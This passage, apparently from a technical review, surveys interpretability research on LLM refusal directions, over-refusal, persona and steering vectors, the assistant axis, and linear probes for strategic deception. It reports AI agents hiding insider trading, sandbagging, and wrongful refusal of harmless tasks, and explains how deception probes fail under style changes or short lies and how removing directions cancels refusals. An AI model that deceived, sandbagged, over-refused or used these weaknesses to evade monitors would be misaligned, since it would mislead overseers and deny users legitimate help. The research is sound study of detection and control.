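- six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice
- two concerned the model's limits, such as requests that treat it as a human being
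- two concerned requests that were incomplete or had no definite answer
- one concerned harmless requests that models wrongly refuse

Each direction was the mean difference between 32 prompts of one kind and 32 ordinary prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. The safety and policy directions were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or the model's limits.

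Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of three models and tested the models on 200 prompts. Half of the prompts called for a refusal and half for an answer, and the researchers chose them so that the unchanged model refused 50% of each group. For five of the directions, the table gives the percentage of each group refused after steering, with the prompts that called for a refusal first.

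| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Unsupported requests | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |

Adding any of the directions raised both refusal rates together, except that the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen. Steering therefore made the models refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse. Some of the similarity between directions is a ceiling effect, since their results can't differ much when every rate is near 100%. However, the two rates also rose together at weaker settings.

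The directions changed how the models refused. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not a person, and steering with the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Other directions led to moral judgements or warnings about illegality.

The effects of removing directions varied more. Removing the direction for one kind of refusal cancelled 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds cancelled 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues report that removing the general safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals. This is hard to reconcile with their pooled test, in which removing that direction cancelled only 2% to 14% of refusals.

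A simple model shows how directions can differ and still have the same effect. Suppose that each kind of refusal has the direction

*d*ᵢ = (*s* + *u*ᵢ)/√2

where *s* is a component shared by all 11 kinds, *u*ᵢ is specific to one kind, and all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If only *s* determines whether the model refuses, the following results hold:

- The cosine between any two of the directions is 0.5.
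- Adding any of them raises the reading along *s* by the same amount, 0.71 for each unit added.
- Removing one kind's direction from a request of another kind removes only half of *s*, which may not be enough to stop the refusal.
- Removing the average of the 11 directions removes all of *s*, because the specific parts mostly cancel out in the average.

A probe could still use the specific parts to identify why the model is refusing, so the activations can contain many readable distinctions even if only one shared component controls the decision. This explanation is too simple to account for the pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular, but it matches most of the pattern.

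Joad and colleagues found similar structure when they applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma and Llama. A small core of features was active in all 11 kinds of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few. Steering with the top refusal features again raised both refusal rates, and steering with random features had much weaker effects. All three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the kinds of refusal more.

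### Judging harm and refusing

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. On ordinary data, the labels "harmful" and "refused" nearly always agree, because a well-trained model refuses harmful requests and answers the rest. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) points out that a high detection score therefore can't show whether a probe measures harm or refusal. The same problem arose in the earlier example, where truth and the nuisance always had the same sign.

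Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Refused harmless requests likewise moved from the harmless group to the refused one. The activations thus seem to reflect first whether the request is harmful and then, a few tokens later, whether the model will refuse it.

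Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which the two should have different effects. They described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Zhao and colleagues give these typical results:

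| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | None | No |
| Making a cake | Harm direction added | Certainly |
| Making a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Making a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Making a bomb | Harm direction subtracted | No |
| Making a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

The bottom row is the most informative. The refusal direction seems to make words that express refusal, including "No", more likely. If it made a request seem more harmful, the answer would have stayed "Certainly". A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may indeed work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting refusal words.

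*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated this kind of test with mixed results. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the strength of the push to that of a random direction. The causal evidence for a separate harm direction is therefore weaker than the evidence from sorting the activations.

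### What the cosines between harm and refusal mean

Several studies have measured the cosine between the two directions. One of them, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also computed both directions from the start of the model's reply.

| Model | Where the directions come from | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Zhao and colleagues) | Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt | about 0.1 |
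| GPT-OSS-20B (Reblitz-Richardson) | Harm at the end of the request, refusal later | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Reblitz-Richardson) | Both at the end of the request | 0.977 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Reblitz-Richardson) | During the model's written reasoning | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Chua and colleagues) | Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt, most layers | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Chua and colleagues) | Both from the reply, layer 27 | 0.69 |
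| Llama-3.1-8B (Chua and colleagues) | Both from the reply, layer 27 | 0.27 |

The low values come from comparing directions at different tokens, where activations may differ for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal. The figure of 0.977 is also inconclusive. Reblitz-Richardson warns that, at the end of the request, the examples used for the two directions overlap so much that a high cosine is almost guaranteed. Zhao and colleagues' comparison avoids both problems because it sorts requests with conflicting labels at one token at a time.

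The separation also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions from the prompt peaked around layer 12 and then fell until they were nearly perpendicular in late layers. Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to Mistral, Phi and Gemma models and found that the separation varied. They describe Qwen as one of the more entangled models, which does not fit their own figures of 0.05 to 0.17. They also chose each model's layer partly for how well it separated the directions, so the comparison may exaggerate the separation.

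Something similar happens when a model should decline because it lacks the information to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared a direction that distinguishes made-up things from real ones with the direction used to change the model's behaviour. Across four models, the cosine between the two was 0.12 to 0.20, which is low but well above the chance level of about 0.02. Gemma 2 2B still invented an answer about 70% of the time, so the model can evidently encode that something is made up without using that information to decline.

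### What refusal depends on

If harm and refusal are separate, one can ask what information the model uses to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 7B with 42 pairs of similar requests, such as handling an employer's money honestly and embezzling it. The experiment patched activations from one request in each pair into the other, only within a subspace of directions for moral content. With 16 directions, the patch reproduced 66% of the full effect on a measure of moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on a measure of refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, along with information outside the moral subspace.

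The evidence is limited because the confidence interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal included zero, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded test. The result also differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where the patch reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, while OLMo's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. The side effects of removing refusal therefore depend on what else the model uses the direction for.

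In a snapshot of OLMo from before chat training, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the later refusal direction. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory LessWrong post, reports that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining steered the chat model modestly in the expected way, and that directions from after pretraining worked much better. Chat training seems to build most of the directions' control over behaviour, starting from a weak precursor.

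### Refusing harmless tasks

Over-refusal happens when a model declines a harmless task because it is worded like a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to label the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" as positive or negative. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied such errors in Llama-3.1-8B across five tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and codebreaking.

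Researchers computed one direction from correctly refused harmful requests and another, the over-refusal direction, from wrongly refused harmless ones, comparing both with harmless requests that the model answered. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41 at layer 17. In the middle layers, activations clustered mainly by task, and wrongly refused requests lay inside the cluster for their task instead of near the harmful requests. The over-refusal direction also varied by task.

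This helps to explain why removing the general refusal direction is a poor way to fix over-refusal. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but reduced over-refusal by less. Using a separate direction for each task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the correct refusals.

Maskey and colleagues also argue that over-refusal occupies more dimensions, because it took more principal components to account for 80% of the variation in its activations. But the wrongly refused requests came from several tasks, and activations differ strongly between tasks at these layers, so some of the extra dimensions may represent the task. A probe could separate the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, and the researchers suspect this reflects the wording of the prompts.

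The overlap between correct and mistaken refusal also varies by model. Joad and colleagues computed their over-refusal direction from questions that merely sound harmful. In their pooled test, removing this direction cancelled 74% of the refusals in Qwen, 33% in Llama and 4% in Gemma.

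## Character traits and steering vectors

Researchers use the same methods on broader traits that are harder to recognise than a refusal, such as how flattering or hostile a chat model is. Adding a vector for one of these traits often changes the model's answers as intended, but it is hard to say what this proves, because many vectors can produce the same change and a single vector can produce several unrelated changes.

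### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to find a direction for almost any trait that one can describe in a sentence. A persona vector is a mean-difference direction computed from the model's own answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a version of it:

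1. A language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both. For "evil", one question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either.
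4. They average the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of each answer and take the mean difference between the two groups.
5. They keep the vector from the layer where steering works best.

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple α of a trait's vector at every token the model writes. According to the textbook, with a vector for "evil", the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical at α = 0.5, includes manipulation and deception at 1.5, and is enthusiastically harmful at 2.5.

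The vector can also serve as a probe. Projecting the activation at the prompt's last token onto the vector gives a score that predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested how closely such scores follow instructions, using system prompts that asked for each trait at five levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. These figures are rough because each trait had only 25 prompts. They also measure how well the scores match what the prompt asked for, which may differ from what the model does.

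Sycophancy may be hard to score because it covers more than one kind of behaviour. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that datasets of sycophantic behaviour fell into two clusters. In two small Llama models, probes transferred very well between datasets in the same cluster but poorly from one cluster to the other.

Persona vectors also help to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as forcibly deleting files, can make it behave badly in general. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can be used to predict and control such changes. *Where is the Mind?* also suggests that this happens because some training methods in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector lies along a persona direction, the training has the same effect as steering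 the model permanently.

This suggests a way to prevent the change. Suppose the model starts with a reading of 0 on the sycophancy vector and needs a reading of 3 to fit the training data. If the researchers add the 3 during training, the model can fit the data without shifting its own reading, which is still near 0 when they stop adding it. The textbook describes this method and another that screens training examples by how far their activations lie along the vector compared with the original model's.

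The directions seem to form long before chat training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 snapshots of OLMo-3 7B. The first usable ones appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end. Early vectors still steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest were about 73 degrees from their final directions. The harm directions in OLMo, by contrast, gained most of their control over behaviour after pretraining. The result was also weaker for one trait in a second model, Apertus-8B, where "evil" vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training hardly affected the chat version.

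Ideally, each vector would change only its own trait. *PERSONA* (2026) computed ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. The vectors for the opposite traits "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine similarity of −0.84, and vectors from different dimensions were roughly perpendicular. Even so, adding the "nervous" vector changed carelessness 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

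*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.09 between trait vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. An average can be small even when some vectors overlap heavily, because positive and negative cosines cancel. In one model the paper studied, the conscientiousness vector pointed away from the refusal direction more than any other trait vector did, so making that model more conscientious also moved it away from refusing.

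When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) removed the overlaps between its trait directions by making them all perpendicular, steering became much weaker, so it separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The part that several traits share may produce much of the effect, as it seemed to for the different kinds of refusal.

Some traits barely change under steering. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at full steering strength. All nine traits connected with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy gained the most. But a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points, so a small gain does not show that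 the default is hard to change. Subtracting the vectors would test this better.

### The assistant axis

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer and ghost, and gave 1,200 answers per role by answering 240 questions under each of five system prompts. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations separately for the fully and partly played answers, which gave one or two vectors per role.

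The first principal component of these vectors ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants, and it was similar in all three models. The default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from one end of this component, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model.

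Steering along the axis changed how readily the models took on other identities. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma adopted a mystical, theatrical style. Stronger steering thus produced a different kind of behaviour, which fits poorly with the idea that the vector's length measures the strength of one feature.

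Readings along the axis also predict behaviour without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell along the axis.

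To test whether drift leads to harm, they gave the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The first turn's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. When the first answer was near the assistant end, the second was rarely harmful. But distance alone predicts harm poorly. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

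Lu and colleagues then tried to limit the drift with activation capping:

*h* → *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted reading. If τ is 2 and the reading is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 × *v* and raises the reading to 2. Readings above 2 don't change. They applied the cap at several neighbouring layers and set τ close to the default assistant's usual reading. The cap reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a role to get around a model's safeguards by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They seem to have chosen the settings using results from the same tests, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high.

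The experiment shows that the axis influences how the model behaves, but not that the assistant's character is a direction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption "is likely flawed", since some of the character may be represented nonlinearly or exist only in the weights.

### When steering has the opposite effect

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect varied widely across inputs, partly because of biases unrelated to the concept. For several concepts, a reasonable change to the prompt made the vector fail. On some inputs, steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) put the share of such inputs in that study at 3% to 50%, depending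 on the model, dataset and layer.

The effects of persona vectors also vary from answer to answer. In one test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a vector for "evil" raised the average score by 11.2 points, but the standard deviation across answers was 26.5. An average like this may come from a few answers that change a lot and many that hardly change.

How well the training pairs agree helps predict how reliable a steering vector will be. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures this agreement as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. If half the pairs differ by (1, 0) and half by (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5), whose cosine with every pair's difference is 0.71. The mean matches neither difference, and steering with it adds some of both to every input.

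Torop and colleagues studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For some heads, the mean difference was an accurate probe for a concept, with higher readings when the concept was present, yet adding that vector made the model express the concept less on average.

They could identify these vectors without generating any text. They steered one head and measured the change in later heads that also detect the concept:

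response = average change in the later head's reading / standard deviation of its normal readings

A positive response means the later head reacts as if the concept were present, but the response to backward vectors tended to be negative. Torop and colleagues used this to decide when to reverse a vector's sign. In 27 of 30 experiments, the correction improved an existing method that steers the heads best at detecting a concept, with gains of 0.9% to 138%. They treat the negative response as a symptom of the reversal and do not claim that it is the cause. One possible cause is that some heads detect a concept and inhibit it, so strengthening their signal would suppress the concept.

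Even if a direction detects a behaviour with a high AUROC, that doesn't establish how steering along it will affect the behaviour, or even whether the behaviour will increase or decrease.

### Averaged vectors and trained ones

Researchers can also train a vector directly instead of averaging activations. They add it to the model's activations, measure how likely the model is to give the answers they want, and adjust the vector in small steps to make those answers more likely. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) says such methods can achieve strong control but are more complex to train, are harder to interpret and have more settings to tune.

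Different steering vectors can have the same effect, so even good control over behaviour does not show what a vector represents. For example, if the output depends only on the first entry of an activation, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this for five traits in two models. Adding perpendicular components to a steering vector, or extracting it by another method, produced vectors with similar effects. The vectors reliably shifted behaviour as intended, but the paper concludes that this alone cannot show that a vector represents a particular concept.

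A vector can work for a trait it wasn't made for. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that existing role vectors from Lu and colleagues' collection rivalled vectors made specifically for sycophancy.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features a sparse autoencoder learned from Gemma-2-2B. If a vector for a concept contains the model's own feature for it, that feature should be among the vector's main components. For all four methods of making vectors, the feature was among the top 20 components in at most 0.4% of cases, which was no better than chance. The autoencoder may partly explain this result, because it may have no feature for the concept or have one with a misleading label.

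### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note by John Hewitt (2026), is the most direct challenge to linear accounts of steering. Hewitt trained steering vectors on common language models for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. The training objective rewarded making the intended answers more likely and penalised shifting the model's output probabilities too far.

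In one experiment, a single direction *v* was trained together with four lengths. At each length, adding the vector steered the model towards a different task without affecting the other three. This contradicts Olah's claim that a vector's length represents the intensity of a feature. If *v* represented negative sentiment and its length the strength of that sentiment, a longer vector should make the text more negative, not start an unrelated task.

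In the other experiment he trained two vectors, each of which steered the model well on its own task. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. This contradicts the claim that features combine by addition, which predicts an answer that does both tasks at once. The two failures are related, because if the four lengths in the first experiment were 1, 2, 3 and 4, adding the vector for task 1 to the vector for task 2 would give the vector for task 3.

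A few neurons are enough to produce this kind of behaviour. Many perceptrons use units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, written ReLU. Let *x* be the length of the added vector, and combine three such units:

ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 × ReLU(*x* − 2) + ReLU(*x* − 3)

The result is 1 when *x* is 2, and 0 when *x* is 1, 3 or 4, so these units respond only to a push of medium length. Other thresholds would give a response at another length. Hewitt's vectors may not work this way, but the example shows why a straight line of activations does not guarantee a steady change in the output.

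An obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are optimised, whereas Olah's claims concern the features that a model uses when it processes text. A training procedure that searches thousands of dimensions may find a direction that has odd effects but that the model never uses. If so, the model's own features may still follow the rules, even though Hewitt has shown that one can build a vector that breaks them.

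Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call mean differences or autoencoder features more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. He argues that the trained vectors steer better and damage text quality less, and that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

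The reply's argument about performance is weak, since a vector can steer well even if the model doesn't normally use it. Its demand for a definition is stronger. One possible definition counts a vector as natural only if activations on ordinary text vary along it by about as much as steering adds. A mean difference at its original length plausibly meets this definition, but the same vector at several times that length, which researchers often use for steering, may not.

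Results for averaged vectors partly support each side. In *PERSONA*, personality scores rose almost linearly with vector strength for nine of the ten vectors (*R*² above 0.94), as the claim about length predicts. Adding vectors worked less well when Zeng and colleagues combined two at full strength for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Some pairs collapsed, meaning that both traits scored more than 20 points lower than each had alone, but only when neither trait was natural. So adding vectors can fail to combine their traits even when the vectors were not optimised. Losing two traits is less surprising than gaining an unrelated third, though, and steering strongly in two directions at once may simply disrupt the model.

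Hewitt also concedes that his experiments do not rule out truly linear directions. He accepts that a network can use a direction linearly in some contexts and calls this an interesting approximation, but he rejects relying on it. He advises expecting that a network may respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and focusing on testing what the intervention does. For a persona vector, that means measuring its effects, including those on other traits, at each strength and in each combination that will be used.

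### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Before Hewitt's note, Makelov and colleagues (2023) made a more precise version of the objection about unnatural vectors. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they argued that activation patching that swaps only the component along one direction can change a model's output through a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose an activation has two entries, (*c*, *d*). The entry *c* is 1 when a trait is present and −1 when it is absent, but the later layers ignore *c*. The entry *d* strongly affects the output but is 0 on all normal inputs. Now take the direction *v* = (0.71, 0.71).

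As a probe, *v* is perfect, because its reading is 0.71 with the trait and −0.71 without it. It also seems to pass a causal test, even though the model never used *v*. Patching the reading of 0.71 into an activation without the trait adds 1.41 × *v* to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second entry, which normally carries no information, is now 1. The patch took that information from the first entry, which has no effect on the output.

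Ablation doesn't reveal the problem either, because removing the component along *v* from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also disturbs the second entry. Patching the whole activation does reveal it, because changing (−1, 0) to (1, 0) keeps the second entry at 0 and leaves the output unchanged. It is therefore a warning sign if patching along one direction has more effect than patching the whole activation.

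The mean difference in this example is (2, 0), and adding it has no effect, so it would not mislead anyone. A trained vector would probably have a nonzero second entry, because training favours whatever changes the output. The danger is therefore greater for trained vectors, including Hewitt's. An averaged vector can still activate a dormant pathway if researchers add enough of it to push the later layers' inputs outside their normal range.

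In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations of a network can also meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions. They did not dispute that a patch can work as in the example. The two groups disagree about which cases should be called illusions and how often directions that pass the usual tests are illusory.

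There is some reason to suspect that steering produces character traits in an unusual way. *Persona Non Grata* concludes that prompting a model into a personality changes its activations differently from steering it into one. This objection applies less to the capping method of Lu and colleagues than to a large fixed push, because capping never raises the reading above a level that the model often reaches without steering.

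## Strategic deception

Strategic deception means misleading someone to achieve something, as when an AI agent trades on inside information and hides this from its manager. People can usually recognise a flattering or hostile answer from its wording, but a lie can use the same words as an honest answer. For example, "I don't know" is a lie only if the model does know. If the activations behind a lie differ from those behind an honest answer, a probe could catch lies that people can't detect from the text. Early results were excellent, and much of the later research is about why similar probes fail on other lies.

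### A probe trained on two instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built on their recipe and describe it as follows:

1. Take a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it as the model's reply to two different prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. The other has "deceptive" instead of "honest".
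2. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five. After "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet said anything true or false.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict which of the two instructions the model received.

The reply is the same in both cases, so the probe can only distinguish them by how the instruction changes the model's internal state. To score a new answer, the researchers average the probe's readings over the answer's tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Averaging can cause the probe to miss a short lie in a long answer. If the 10 tokens of a lie have readings of 4 and the other 90 tokens have readings of 0, the answer scores 0.4.

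Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios far more complex than the training facts, including role-play, concealing insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities). Natarajan and colleagues report that the AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. However, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that such probes were not yet robust enough to be a defence on their own.

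One of the headline figures, that the probe caught 96% of the deceptive role-play answers at the 1% threshold, was also too high. Cooney and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores each answer by averaging its token readings, but the code set the threshold using individual token readings pooled across all the ordinary answers. With a threshold based on whole-answer averages, the probe caught 73.2%.

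Pooling tokens across answers can set the threshold too low because longer answers contribute more tokens. Suppose that, of 100 ordinary answers, 98 are 100 tokens long with low readings and two are five tokens long with high readings. The high readings make up only 10 of 9,810 tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed can flag both short answers, which are 2% of the answers. This mistake does not affect the AUROC.

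### What else sets off the probe

Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on AI misalignment, tested the probes on answers that contain falsehoods but are not meant to mislead anyone, and the probes often flagged these too. Some of the answers were sarcastic or followed a request for wrong answers only. Others were given in character, for example as a medieval peasant, or recited or translated a deceptive line.

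Deception probes can also flag truthful answers as deceptive. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the prompt casts the model as a spokesperson who must protect Boeing's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may respond to a mismatch between the answer and the role, since a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

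To find out what the probes respond to, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* built three sets of examples in which truth and some other property point in opposite directions:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so a false answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not ask the model to say it.
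- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", disobeys the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", obeys it.

All eight earlier probes in the study failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed on 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in character, for example as a flat-earther or an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. They did especially badly when the true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. If the prompts differ, a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. The prompt is also the only difference between the two classes in the original training data. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with the instructions, did best overall and passed all three tests.

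The two critical studies disagree about what counts as a lie, so no probe could satisfy both. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, so a medieval physician's false answer counts as one. *Position* treats a medieval peasant's false answer as honest because the character has no intention to deceive.

### One probe or several

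Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than what the model says. The figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The two classes differ only in the instruction, so rewriting it changes what the probe learns, whether that is an intention, a role or a style of speaking.

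If the instructions matter so much, a probe might work better when its instructions describe the kind of deception it has to detect. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment, white lies and lying under pressure. The table compares the original instructions with whichever of the 16 worked best on each dataset. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give without pressure.

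| Dataset | Original instructions (AUROC) | Best of the 16 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The specialised probes gained 0.108 on average, while the best single probe for all ten datasets gained only 0.032. But this comparison favours the specialised probes, because the researchers chose each one using the labels of the same dataset they scored it on. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time. This is far above the 6% expected by chance, but too low for the full gain to be reliable.

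They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only eight. The readings of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so these probes seem to measure nearly the same thing. When Cooney's team trained probes on these more varied instructions for 31 models, the typical result was slightly worse than with the original pair. Matching a probe to a known threat may help, but there is little evidence that a mixture of instructions produces a good general detector.

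### Changes of style

A deception probe can also fail when only the style of the text changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style changed. Adding several styles to the training data brought their average AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not in the training data.

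This is good evidence that the original failure came from narrow training data, because a probe with the same architecture could still find a usable signal in the activations. It doesn't show that training on more styles would help with new kinds of deception, and Kumar's probes transferred poorly from one kind to another.

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because one dimension of the activations, the leading principal component, gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more dimensions recovered the signal. But a full linear probe also reads a single direction, and it was nearly perfect on the clean data. One direction can therefore separate the two classes within a dataset, but it isn't the leading principal component, and a different dataset may need a different direction.

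### Giving the probe fewer dimensions

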